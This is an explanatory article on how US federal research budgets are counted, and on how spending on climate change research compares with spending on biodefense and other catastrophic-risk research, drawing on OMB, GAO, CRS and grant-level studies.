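# How Government Research Budgets Divide Money Between Climate Change and Catastrophic Risks from Technology

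## How public research money is budgeted and counted

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and legal scholar, wrote in *Catastrophe* (2004) that there were no estimates of the percentage of federal research and development (R&D) spending that went to protection against catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. The United States government was then spending about $120 billion a year on R&D. The closest figure Posner could offer was federal spending on defense against terrorists armed with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was $571 million in 2002, including a mid-year supplement of $203 million, and more than $2 billion in 2003. That figure covers only one group of catastrophic risks and does not measure research spending.

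Governments fund research on climate change and on catastrophic risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), and they publish detailed spending tables for some of these subjects. No official budget line shows all four together, so Posner's question still has no official answer. Anyone who wants the comparison has to assemble it from documents that budget offices wrote for other purposes, and the result depends heavily on seemingly routine accounting choices.

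### The stages of a federal budget

The American fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes the name of the calendar year in which it ends. Before it starts, the president sends Congress a budget request. Congress then passes appropriation acts, which set the enacted level. An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money for a stated purpose. When the agency signs a contract or awards a grant, it incurs an obligation, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines as a legally binding commitment. An outlay is the payment that later fulfills the obligation. Uncommitted budget authority lapses after the period set by law, typically one or several years.

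Congress also passes authorization acts, which set up programs and sometimes name a sum that a later appropriation may provide. An agency usually can't spend any of that sum until Congress appropriates it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of research at American universities, had an authorized level of $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research staff. The president requested $3.9 billion for that year. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, according to *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* by the engineering society ASME.

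Budget requests have been an especially poor guide to actual funding lately. In *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), CRS found that Congress gave each of the five largest research agencies more for fiscal 2026 than the president had requested. For fiscal 2027, the president has again requested about $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion below the 2026 enacted level, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

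Appropriations, obligations and outlays for the same year can also differ widely, because agencies often commit and pay out money years after Congress provides it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, received about $1.16 billion in regular appropriations for fiscal 2025, according to the House Science Committee. Its R&D obligations that year were $8.1 billion and its R&D outlays $2.8 billion, according to preliminary figures in *Federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development, and R&D plant*, a table by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office inside NSF. In *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, NCSES attributes the jump in obligations to money from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act that NIST was only then committing.

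For the government as a whole, the amounts at each stage are closer together, but the gaps are still large compared with the budget of any single research subject. President Biden requested $201.9 billion for R&D in fiscal 2025, according to CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024). The 2025 edition put budget authority for that year at $192.2 billion, while NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) put it at $188.6 billion. Obligations for the same year were $198.7 billion and outlays $185.2 billion, both preliminary. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by $16.7 billion, which is more than the whole federal R&D budget for general science.

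The Congressional Research Service's (CRS) totals for budget authority fall from $202.3 billion in fiscal 2024 to $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025, although Congress had carried the 2024 funding levels over into 2025. CRS listed several possible causes, including older money that agencies reported under 2024 and shifts from research to other work within the same accounts, but it could not determine which were responsible.

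A comparison between two subjects therefore has to use figures from the same stage of the budget process. If it sets one subject's request against another's outlays, part of the difference will come from Congress's changes to the request and the delay before money is spent. Comparisons between countries need the same care. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, lets each government report budget authority, obligations or outlays, as long as it keeps to the same measure.

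### What the federal total contains

NCSES puts federal budget authority for R&D at $199.3 billion in fiscal 2024, the latest year with final figures. It breaks this total down by budget function, the broad categories of purpose used to classify the whole federal budget.

| Budget function, fiscal 2024 | R&D budget authority ($ millions) | Share, worked out from the dollar amounts |
|---|---|---|
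| National defense | 105,686 | 53.0% |
| Health | 47,206 | 23.7% |
| General science and basic research | 15,659 | 7.9% |
| Space flight and research | 10,215 | 5.1% |
| Energy | 6,140 | 3.1% |
| Natural resources and environment | 3,247 | 1.6% |
| All other functions | 11,190 | 5.6% |
| Total | 199,342 | 100% |

NCSES also publishes its own percentages, but those for the smaller functions appear to be in the wrong rows. For instance, the 1.3 percent listed for natural resources and environment is the share for commerce.

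Congress does not vote on a total for federal research and development (R&D). The federal budget has no R&D account, and most research money is part of general program funding and isn't labeled as research. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, requires every agency with more than $10 million a year in R&D to report how much of its money fits the official definition. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) then bases its count mainly on reports from 25 agencies, which account for about 99 percent of federal R&D. OMB used to publish its own government-wide analysis with the budget but left it out for fiscal 2026, so the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had to calculate a total from figures OMB emailed.

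The federal definition of R&D has changed over the years, and this has changed the total. In 2016 OMB narrowed the meaning of "development", chiefly to exclude upgrades to military systems already in use or ready for full production. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon had $51.4 billion in the categories that no longer count as R&D. Including that money would bring the federal total to about $251 billion, while excluding all national defense would reduce it to $93.7 billion. The choice of total affects a subject's budget share, which is spending on that subject divided by the total. A subject that receives $1 billion a year has a share of 0.4 percent under the old definition, 0.5 percent under the current one, and 1.1 percent if only civilian R&D is counted.

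Of the $3.2 billion under the natural resources and environment function, $2.7 billion was for what NCSES calls R&D plant, which covers facilities and major equipment such as research vessels. Counting only the conduct of research therefore leaves out five-sixths of that function.

A reader also can't find what the government spends on a risk by looking up the budget function that sounds closest to it. NCSES assigns each activity to only one function, and it puts nearly all Pentagon research, including medical research, under national defense. A study of a dangerous virus therefore counts as health if the National Institutes of Health pays for it and as defense if the Pentagon does. Assigning each activity to one function prevents double counting, but the figures then don't show any of its secondary aims.

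### The missing heading

Statisticians who compare research budgets across countries use a different scheme, the Nomenclature for the Analysis and Comparison of Scientific Programmes and Budgets (NABS). It sorts research by social or economic objective under 14 headings, such as health, energy and defense, but has no heading for protection against catastrophic risk.

*New structure of the NABS* spreads the relevant subjects across several chapters of the classification. Climatic and meteorological research comes under exploration of the earth, protection of the atmosphere and climate under environment, and renewable energy and carbon capture under energy. The control of communicable disease comes under health. The classification places nanotechnology within engineering and computer science within natural science, both in the large chapters for the general advancement of knowledge. Neither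 field has a separate entry for research on its dangers. The entries closest to catastrophic risk are protection against natural hazards, under environment, and social assistance after sudden natural, technological or social changes.

Categories with similar names in the two schemes can also cover different research. American research under the international "environment" heading came to $550 million in fiscal 2024, compared with the $3.2 billion under natural resources and environment in the federal budget.

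National governments can choose the headings in their own budget documents, and the United States does not use one for catastrophic risks from technology. In the *Research and Development* chapter of its fiscal 2025 budget, the White House gave sums for climate research ($4.5 billion), clean energy innovation (over $10.7 billion) and a cancer initiative (more than $3.4 billion), along with a list of AI programs by agency. Anyone looking for spending on catastrophic risk has to search such lists for individual items. One of the AI items was $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, partly to assess whether someone could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. An analyst could count that money as spending on AI risk, biological risk, or both.

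### Three ways of counting a subject

When a subject has no budget heading of its own, someone has to decide which spending counts toward it. Often each agency decides for itself and reports its spending, and a coordinating office adds up the reports in a table called a crosscut. The United States has crosscuts for climate change research, nanotechnology and information technology, all of which CRS covers among the government's multiagency initiatives. The main advantage of this method is that agencies know their own programs better than any outsider does. But two agencies can interpret the same guidance differently, and an agency may benefit from appearing active on a popular subject. Federal auditors have examined the climate crosscut for these problems.

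Outside analysts can instead read budget documents and tag whole programs by their stated purpose. Anyone can repeat the tagging and dispute the results, but a program description of a few lines may be too short to show how millions of dollars are spent.

The most detailed method is to classify all or a sample of individual grants by their titles and abstracts, as some analysts have done for AI safety. This comes closest to showing what researchers do with the money, but it works only where funders publish their grants, so it tends to miss secret research and work inside government laboratories. Secrecy also affects the official totals, since NCSES's survey of obligations leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency.

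A hypothetical example shows how widely the methods' results can differ. Suppose an agency runs a $10 million program to read the genomes of viruses faster, aiming to improve diagnosis in hospitals and to give early warning of a large outbreak, whether natural or deliberate. The program awards 20 grants of $500,000 each. Ten concern only hospital diagnosis, six concern only outbreak warning, and four concern both. The question is how much of the program to count as research on catastrophic biological risk.

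| Method | Rule | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscut | The agency reports the whole program as relevant | $10 million |
| Crosscut | The agency estimates a relevant share of 40 percent | $4 million |
| Crosscut | The agency reports nothing, since it regards the program as hospital research | $0 |
| Tagging programs | Count a program only if the risk is its main aim | $0 |
| Tagging programs | Count a program if the risk is one of its aims | $10 million |
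| Classifying grants | Count grants on outbreak warning only | $3 million |
| Classifying grants | Count those and the grants with both aims | $5 million |

Each of these answers comes from applying a reasonable rule to the same program. The crosscut is the hardest to check if the agency publishes its figure without its reasoning. The OECD addresses a similar problem with budget items that are only partly research, suggesting that statisticians set a coefficient for the research share and make it public as far as possible. Readers can then dispute a figure such as 40 percent if they think it is wrong.

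Crosscuts can also overlap, so adding them together is unsafe without checking for shared programs. If the virus program relied on machine learning, an AI crosscut might include the same $10 million, and the combined total would count it twice. Budget functions do not have this problem because of the one-function rule.

### Narrow and broad counts, protection and capability

Much of the disagreement in the example comes from how a count treats programs with more than one aim. A narrow count includes only primary-purpose programs, whose main stated aim is to address the risk in question. A broad count also includes multi-purpose programs, which address the risk alongside other aims. Because the virus program's main aim is hospital diagnosis, it adds nothing to a narrow count of biological risk research and $10 million to a broad one, though its grants suggest that the actual figure is $3 million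 to $5 million.

The narrow count is usually about the minimum spent on a subject, and the broad count about the maximum. The narrow count can be too high, because a primary-purpose program may pay for work of quite general use. The broad count can be too low, because a general science program may contain a highly relevant grant that neither count includes. The choice of definition hardly matters when the two counts are close, but if the broad count is ten times the narrow one, any single figure for the subject depends on the definition at least as much as on the spending.

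Even a careful count of research spending can mislead if it mixes protective research with capability research. Protective research aims to understand, prevent or limit a harm, while capability research aims to make a technology more powerful or useful, which may add to the danger. A grant to make synthetic DNA cheaper and a grant to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences both fund biotechnology research, but only the screening grant is protective. Similarly, total spending on AI or nanotechnology research doesn't show how much a government spends on safety.

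Climate research is mostly protective because it seeks to understand a harm, whereas AI research also includes work to make the technology more powerful. Clean energy is harder to classify, since it limits emissions but is also a product that people want to buy. Comparing all climate research with all AI research would therefore make AI risk look far better funded than it is.

Some research is both defensive and potentially harmful. For example, an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily can help health officials learn which mutations to watch for, but it also adds to the means of doing harm. Analysts can seldom classify such a project from its program title, and two who read the full proposal may still disagree.

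## Climate change research in the United States budget

The United States government has published two counts of its spending on climate change, one nearly five times as large as the other. The U.S. Global Change Research Program, which coordinates environmental research across federal agencies, counts only science. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counts largely the same science, plus clean energy technology and aid to other countries. OMB's total for fiscal 2017 was $13.2 billion, including $2.8 billion for science.

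### The science count

Congress set up the Global Change Research Program in 1990 but gave it no research budget of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), Congress appropriates the money directly to the 15 member agencies and departments. Each runs its own research and decides how much of it to report as a contribution to the program. The program publishes the combined figures in a yearly report to Congress, *Our Changing Planet*. The reported total was about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2023, the latest year available as of July 2025.

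| Spending reported to the crosscut (millions of 2023 dollars) | 2010 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, the space agency | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,774 |
| National Science Foundation | 384 | 267 | 836 |
| Department of Commerce | 434 | 333 | 588 |
| Department of Energy | 205 | 278 | 380 |
| Department of the Interior | 76 | 41 | 252 |
| Department of Agriculture | 133 | 121 | 198 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 5 | 11 | 187 |
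| All others | 81 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 2,668 | 2,677 | 4,247 |

Adjusted for inflation, the total barely changed between 2010 and 2020, then rose by 59 percent in three years. Nearly two-thirds of the increase from 2020 to 2021 came from two agencies. The amount reported by the National Science Foundation (NSF) rose from $267 million to $709 million, and the Interior Department's rose from $41 million to $222 million. Congress may have given them more money for this research, or they may have begun to count research they were already funding. The crosscut doesn't show which, because it includes only the amounts that agencies chose to report.

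The crosscut covers more than climate research. The 1990 act defines global change to include changes in land productivity, water resources, atmospheric chemistry and ecosystems, so a study of soil or the ozone layer can qualify. The research also falls under several budget functions, which is how the crosscut for 2023 could exceed the $3.2 billion in research and development (R&D) funding for the entire natural resources and environment function in 2024.

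The U.S. Global Change Research Program's budget crosscut leaves out some large costs. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of satellite systems, which are left out although they supply important data on global change. *Our Changing Planet* (2024), the program's own report, describes the gap more narrowly, as "operational assets" that also serve climate research, such as the weather satellites of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Energy Department's supercomputers.

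The narrower description is probably better, because the science figures seem to include NASA's research satellites. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in *Climate Change* (2005) that NASA's reported climate funding varies with the development cycle of its satellites. Leaving out a weather satellite is defensible, since forecasters would need it anyway, but it means the crosscut understates what the country spends to observe its climate. Five of the 15 members, including the Defense Department, also have no figure for 2023.

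### The wider count

OMB counted climate funding because Congress repeatedly asked it to in annual appropriations acts. GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) covers the three reports OMB issued in 2010, 2013 and January 2017, and gives a total of more than $154 billion in reported climate funding since 1993.

| Category in OMB's count ($ millions, not adjusted for inflation) | 2010, enacted | 2017, requested | Share of 2017 total |
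|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy technology | 5,504 | 8,978 | 68% |
| Science | 2,122 | 2,775 | 21% |
| International assistance | 1,080 | 1,426 | 11% |
| Adaptation (Interior Department only) | 65 | not reported | – |
| Adjustment for programs in several categories | – | −26 | – |
| Total | 8,771 | 13,153 | 100% |

The $13.2 billion is a request. It is $4.4 billion more than the enacted level for 2010, but Congress may not have approved the full increase. Presidents had asked for large increases before. The fiscal 2014 request included nearly $7.9 billion for clean energy technology, 37 percent more than in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014*.

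The total also includes spending that is not R&D. The clean energy technology category covers deployment as well as research, and it ranges from solar, wind and nuclear power to building insulation and more efficient car engines. The economic stimulus act of 2009 gave the Energy Department $25.2 billion in this category, several times the department's regular clean energy funding for the year. The Congressional Research Service includes the stimulus in its total of about $77 billion for fiscal 2008 to 2013, where it makes up more than a third. GAO leaves it out of its comparison so that the figures match those in its earlier audits. The two series therefore differ greatly over the period.

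OMB's count also omits much of the government's spending on climate change. OMB lists tax breaks for clean energy separately. In the fiscal 2014 request, these came to $9.8 billion, compared with $11.6 billion for everything in the main count. The count also leaves out most spending on adaptation, meaning preparation for a changed climate, which OMB staff told GAO that agencies don't track. If an agency builds a sea wall higher to allow for rising seas, for example, it may not record any of the cost as climate spending.

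The count also excludes disaster relief, crop and flood insurance, and firefighting. The government spent an estimated $357 billion over a decade on the direct costs of severe weather and fire, and OMB conceded that it could not say how much of this was due to climate change. These omissions have little effect on a comparison of research budgets, since almost none of the money would have paid for research. The deployment spending included in the count distorts the comparison more.

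Even the figures for climate science spending differ between sources. For fiscal 2010, GAO gives $2,122 million and the Congressional Research Service gives $2,238 million, although both worked largely from OMB's reports. The Congressional Research Service also warns against adding up agencies' own figures, because two agencies that cooperate on a program may each report its full cost.

### The 2005 audit

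For its 2005 audit, GAO compared the reports that OMB and the science program had issued for fiscal 1993 to 2004, and asked the responsible officials about unexplained changes in the reports' contents. Reported climate funding rose from $2.35 billion to $5.09 billion over that period, an increase of 55 percent after inflation. GAO concluded that it was unclear whether funding had really grown that much.

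The change in reported technology funding from 2002 to 2003 shows why the auditors had doubts. It rose by $918 million, the largest one-year increase in the period. About 47 percent of the increase came from accounts that OMB had not listed before, such as $152 million for NASA work that included cutting aircraft emissions. More than half came from two Energy Department accounts. The nuclear energy account rose from $32 million to $257 million, and the account for fusion, carbon storage and hydrogen rose from $35 million to $298 million. OMB had widened the definitions of some accounts that year without saying exactly how.

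The new accounts and the two enlarged ones explain nearly all of the increase. Some of it may have been new money, but nobody could tell from the reports how much. OMB officials explained the nuclear figures by saying that the previous administration had not counted nuclear programs as climate change work, while the new one did. A change of administration could therefore add existing reactor research to the climate budget.

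After fiscal 2001, OMB also stopped labeling programs as directly or indirectly related to climate change, a useful distinction similar to the one between primary-purpose and multi-purpose programs. Of the $810 million for energy conservation in 2001, it had classed $619 million as direct and $191 million as indirect. The indirect part consisted of grants to states and grants for insulating poor families' homes, mainly to lower their heating bills. By 2003 OMB was reporting energy conservation as a single sum of $880 million.

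The science figures were more consistent than the technology figures. From 1998 to 2004, OMB and the science program reported identical totals in four of the seven years and differed by no more than $8 million in the others. In 1996 and 1997 the gap had been 9 to 10 percent, mostly because the program had reclassified some research and OMB had not. However, the program broke down its total in seven different ways over the 12 years. Technology funding, the category with the least stable definition, also grew fastest, by 143 percent after inflation, compared with 9 percent for science.

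OMB officials replied that Congress had recently given them only 45 days after the budget request to produce each report, so they had to rely on agencies' quick estimates. Each report also met a one-time requirement, and nobody had told them to keep the same format. OMB agreed to GAO's recommendations on format and content, including one to explain any changes, and said it was studying the others.

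Congress had asked for obligations and expenditures, the money that agencies had committed or spent. OMB instead reported budget authority, on the grounds that the relevant committees generally used that measure and had not objected. The wider count has therefore mostly shown what agencies had permission to commit, rather than what they awarded.

### The 2018 audit

In its later audit, GAO asked how much of the reported money went to programs whose main purpose was to address climate change. It examined six agencies, the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense and Energy, NASA, and NSF, which together accounted for 89 percent of the climate funding OMB reported for 2014. Because GAO picked these agencies for their size rather than at random, its results don't extend to the agencies it left out.

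The auditors read the agencies' budget justifications for fiscal 2010 to 2017, in which the agencies explain their requests to Congress. They searched the program descriptions for terms such as "climate change", "renewable energy" and "adaptation", then sorted the programs by stated purpose. They counted a climate modeling program as primary-purpose, for example, and a clean energy program meant to help rural economies as multi-purpose.

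GAO judged that 18 of 533 programs had climate change as their primary purpose. Their requested funding for 2017 was $632 million, about 6 percent of the $11.4 billion that OMB reported for the six agencies. That total covers only 14 programs, because the other four had no funding that year. The three largest programs made up nearly two-thirds of the total: NOAA's climate research program ($190 million), a NASA satellite that measures the thickness of polar ice ($112 million), and the Energy Department's climate and earth system modeling ($104 million).

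The broad count for these agencies is 18 times the narrow one. Removing clean energy and foreign aid from the broad count narrows the gap, but the $632 million is still only 23 percent of OMB's science category for the whole government.

Solar research can cut emissions whatever Congress's reason for funding it, so the 6 percent figure does not show that agencies mislabeled the other 94 percent. Of the 515 multi-purpose programs, 331 worked on clean energy, mainly for reasons such as lower costs, cleaner air and less dependence on foreign fuel. Congress gave energy security as a reason for creating the Energy Department in 1977, well before climate change became a major political subject. The purpose matters more when estimating how much the government spends because of climate change, since much of this research would probably have gone ahead anyway.

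Another 137 programs did scientific work with several uses, such as NOAA's observations of the atmosphere, which serve storm forecasts as well as climate models. The other 47 covered adaptation, international assistance or a mixture of categories. One, run by the Army, studied the ecosystems of its training ranges, partly so that troops could keep using them.

The main weakness of sorting whole programs is that it misses climate projects funded through broader programs, as at NSF. GAO found no primary-purpose climate program there, although NSF had reported over $300 million a year to the science crosscut in the early 2010s. NSF runs broad programs and selects individual projects within them, so a grant to study melting glaciers can be entirely about climate change while the program that pays for it is not. The narrow count therefore includes nothing for NSF, which funds a great deal of climate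 science, and $632 million is too low an estimate of climate change research.

The narrow count may also be too high. Officials at the Global Change Research Program told GAO that even the programs it includes did research for their own agencies' missions, such as agriculture, and treated climate change as a crosscutting issue rather than a primary purpose. By that standard, the count would be close to zero. The number of programs is also a poor measure of effort, because GAO counted each line item in a budget justification as one program, and agencies divide their budgets differently.

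The narrow count also varies from year to year, partly because of the satellites. Funding for the polar ice satellite rose from $39 million in 2010 to $182 million in 2014, then fell as the work advanced. The total for all 18 programs fell from $619 million in 2014 to $510 million in 2016, though the 2017 request was higher. Because NASA was finishing the satellite during this period, the drop does not necessarily mean a retreat from climate research.

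The chairman of the House Science Committee had requested the audit, partly to look for waste. GAO found that the 18 programs were spread over four agencies but found no sign of duplication among them.

GAO recommended that OMB send Congress, with any future count, funding figures for programs whose costs climate change is likely to raise, such as flood insurance, and an analysis of overlap among climate programs. OMB staff generally agreed with the findings but rejected both recommendations. They said that existing budget procedures dealt with these matters, that climate projections were too uncertain, and that any list of exposed programs would be subjective. GAO answered that OMB had itself identified such programs in earlier budgets. GAO had the better case on this point, but its recommendations would have done little to clarify research spending, because neither would have brought back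 the old labels for direct and indirect programs. Those labels would have made GAO's own sorting of programs largely unnecessary.

### Counting grants worldwide

Two international studies, both with the energy policy scholar Benjamin Sovacool as an author, have tried to measure climate research funding grant by grant. Neither provides an estimate of American spending that could replace the official ones.

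*The misallocation of climate research funding*, the earlier study, by Overland and Sovacool, used Dimensions, a commercial database of research grants, with data on 4.3 million awards worth $1.3 trillion from 333 funders in 37 countries. Overland and Sovacool searched the awards' titles and summaries for two sets of keywords. The short set had nine terms, such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas", and the long set had 89, including "renewable energy", "photovoltaic" and "electric vehicle". Awards matching the short set received 2.38 percent of all the funding from 1990 to 2018, and those matching the long set received 4.59 percent.

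Adding the clean energy terms, along with many narrower scientific ones, nearly doubled the share. Including clean energy raises the official American counts much more, partly because OMB's figures also cover deployment and foreign aid. The authors think the higher share is an overestimate, since a project can mention one of the 89 terms without being about climate change.

The database contains only competitive grants, which is a serious limit. In China, France and Germany, much research money goes to institutions as general funding with no stated topic. In the United States, counting only competitive grants would miss most spending on satellites and work in government laboratories, which are a large part of the climate research budget. The 2.38 to 4.59 percent is best read as the share of climate projects among competitive grants, not among all public research.

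Overland and Sovacool focused mainly on how little of the money went to social science. They put the natural and technical sciences at $40 billion and the social sciences and humanities at $4.6 billion. After having a random sample of 1,500 social science grants classified by hand, they concluded that social research on reducing emissions received $393 million, or 0.12 percent of all research funding and 5.21 percent of climate research funding.

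These figures don't fit together. Based on the study's totals, 0.12 percent would be roughly $1.6 billion and 5.21 percent would be about $2.3 billion. The two percentages are consistent with each other if climate research is at the low end of its range, so the dollar figure is more likely to be wrong. It may cover only the grants in the sample. The error doesn't affect the overall share for climate research, which came from the keyword searches.

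Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022), in *Science for whom?*, built their own dataset instead. They searched the public records of 154 research funders in 17 countries and the European Commission, using 71 search strings, and found 114,201 possible projects from 1990 to 2020. Removing duplicates, unfunded projects and incomplete records left 45,200. They wrote to the leaders of all these projects, but 20,330 projects had contact details that no longer worked or leaders who had died. They picked 1,500 of the remaining 24,870 at random and asked each leader to complete a questionnaire, which gave them a final sample of 1,000 projects worth $2.27 billion.

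| Subject | Share of the 1,000 projects |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to climate change | 36.2% |
| Energy systems | 27.7% |
| Transport | 13.1% |
| Climate engineering, including carbon removal | 11.7% |
| Industrial emissions | 11.4% |

Adaptation is far ahead here, but it made up only 1 percent of OMB's count in the fiscal 2014 request. The first figure is a share of projects in many countries, most of them fairly small, while OMB's is a share of American dollars in a count dominated by energy technology. OMB's adaptation category was also badly incomplete. Still, the contrast suggests that adaptation research is better represented among grants than in official totals, where agencies often have no separate line for it.

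Sovacool and colleagues' sample provides very little evidence about how the United States divides its climate budget. They call it "illustrative, but by no means fully representative". They searched only in English, and British funders and the European Commission supplied about three-quarters of the money in the sample. The U.S. Department of Energy supplied 0.3 percent, although it dominates OMB's clean energy category. A single $100 million project on efficient engines for military aircraft made up more than 4 percent of the total.

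The study is more valuable for what it shows about public records. More than half of the projects the search found had too little information to use. Of the 1,500 project leaders the researchers approached at the end, 79 said they could not remember the project or had led it only in name, and one did not know how much money it had received.

### Requests, appropriations and awards since 2025

In April 2025, the government canceled the contract that supported the Global Change Research Program's coordination office, according to news reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. The consulting firm ICF had held the contract through NASA. The office was tiny compared with the research it coordinated, with a budget of $8.1 million in fiscal 2020. In 2022, it had 25 contract staff and three federal employees on loan from their agencies. By July 2, 2025, the program's website was offline,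 and the government had reportedly dismissed the people writing the next National Climate Assessment, the program's main report on climate change in the United States.

None of this directly cut research grants, because research money had never passed through the office, but it did interrupt the reporting. The program had published no crosscut for any year after fiscal 2023, so the official count of science funding ends before the changes that many readers would most like to measure.

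The program did not end in 2025. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the administration had reconstituted it under Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often criticizes climate science on social media. In August, the administration proposed amending the most recent National Climate Assessment, which would weaken the assessment's role in federal policy, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026). In September, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, a senior House Democrat, asked the White House to remove Wielicki, according to her announcement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki as Leader of Climate Research Office* (2026).

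The program may operate without producing a new crosscut. The 1990 act requires a climate assessment at least every four years, and the next one is due in 2027. But GAO noted that the act's requirement to report each agency's spending had lapsed in 2000, and that the program had kept supplying the figures anyway. OMB's wider count has an even weaker basis because it depended on a clause that Congress had to repeat in appropriations acts. Even when the clause was in force, OMB skipped some reports and delivered others late.

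Without a current crosscut, the best available guide to climate research spending is the budgets of the agencies that do the research. The president requested deep cuts for fiscal 2026 and 2027 at NSF, the second-largest contributor to the crosscut in 2023. Congress rejected the 2026 cuts and appropriated more than twice the requested amount.

Much of the funding for climate research in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, depends on the annual appropriations bill for commerce, justice and science. The bill covers NASA, NSF and the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA. These three reported 75 percent of the crosscut in fiscal 2023. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion in regular discretionary budget authority. That sum would also fund federal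 law enforcement and preparations for the 2030 census, so climate research funding can't be calculated from it. The total is also a committee recommendation, not an enacted level.

The amount Congress enacts does not by itself determine how much climate researchers receive. Where climate research has its own budget line, as it did at NOAA and the Energy Department in GAO's 2018 audit, Congress can set an amount for it and later check whether the agency spent it. The audit found no such line at NSF, so even if Congress restored the agency's whole budget, NSF could still award fewer grants for climate research and more for other subjects within the same broad programs. That shift would appear only in the agency's record of grants, not in the budget request or the appropriation.

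## Biodefense and biosecurity research in the United States budget

Climate spending is hard to count mainly because analysts disagree about how much clean energy to include. To count spending on biological risk, they first have to decide which risks to include. The federal government funds defense against deliberate attacks with diseases or toxins, preparedness for natural pandemics, laboratory safety, and oversight of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

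A catastrophe caused by biotechnology would most likely begin with an attack or a laboratory accident. Laboratory safety and research oversight make accidents less likely, and oversight can also keep dangerous methods away from attackers. Defense against attack includes prevention, such as securing foreign laboratories, and response, such as making vaccines. Pandemic preparedness doesn't prevent attacks or accidents, but much of it would help afterwards, because vaccine factories and hospital wards are useful whether or not someone engineered the disease.

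Some spending on defense against biological attacks has little bearing on the risk of a global catastrophe. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an anthrax attack could kill many people in one city but would not cause a pandemic. A count limited to defense against attacks therefore includes some such spending and omits general pandemic work that could matter a great deal.

### The outside counts

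Posner's chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* gives terrorism defense figures of $571 million for 2002 and more than $2 billion for 2003, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, counted only spending related to biological weapons but reached much larger totals of $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001, $5.0 billion in 2002 and $5.6 billion in 2003. Of the 2002 total, the health department had $3.0 billion and the Postal Service, which had carried anthrax letters the year before, had $587 million.

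Posner's figures therefore can't cover all federal spending on the subject. They may include only some agencies, or only research. The timing of the growth also differs between the two sources. Posner's total more than tripled between 2002 and 2003, while most of the growth in the center's count came a year earlier.

The best-known series of counts of federal biodefense spending began as yearly articles titled "Billions for Biodefense", by researchers at a Baltimore center that is now part of Johns Hopkins University. The tenth article, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013), covered nine departments and agencies from fiscal 2001 to the 2014 budget request. Sell and Watson read the agencies' budget summaries and justifications to Congress, and asked agency staff for further figures. They left out general disaster programs that did not mention biodefense,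 money solely for pandemic influenza, and military programs with no civilian use.

Sell and Watson then sorted the programs into two groups. Biodefense-only programs dealt entirely with preventing, preparing for or limiting deliberate biological attacks on civilians. One example is BioWatch, a Homeland Security program for detecting such attacks early. Multi-purpose programs, such as grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies, had at least one major element aimed at biodefense but also served other purposes. Adding them to the biodefense-only total turns a narrow count into a broad one.

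| Fiscal year | All civilian biodefense ($ millions) | Biodefense-only programs ($ millions) | Biodefense-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 24,373 | 6,355 | 26% |
| 2006 | 5,840 | 671 | 11% |
| 2007 | 5,486 | 646 | 12% |
| 2008 | 5,455 | 615 | 11% |
| 2009 | 8,176 | 2,783 | 34% |
| 2010 | 5,654 | 435 | 8% |
| 2011 | 5,734 | 558 | 10% |
| 2012 | 5,560 | 478 | 9% |
| 2013, estimated | 5,857 | 517 | 9% |
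| 2014, requested | 6,693 | 835 | 12% |
| Total | 78,827 | 13,893 | 18% |

The jump in 2009 comes from Project BioShield, a fund that guarantees companies a buyer for drugs and vaccines with little commercial market. Congress gave the fund about $5.6 billion in installments in 2004, 2005 and 2009, and officials spent it over a decade. Without BioShield, the total for 2009 is $6.0 billion. Most of the increase in the 2014 request was for building a laboratory to study animal diseases.

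Less than a third of the narrow count was for research. Of the $517 million for 2013, $241 million was for a Pentagon program that works with foreign countries on laboratory security and disease surveillance, and $115 million was for BioWatch. The remaining $161 million covered research programs at Homeland Security and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the cost of running one biodefense laboratory.

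The narrow count included no health department funding for 2012 or 2013, although the broad count included about $4 billion a year. The department's main biodefense research program, at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), also pays for basic studies of infection and immunity, so Sell and Watson classed the whole program as multi-purpose. GAO's narrow count of climate programs left out the National Science Foundation for much the same reason.

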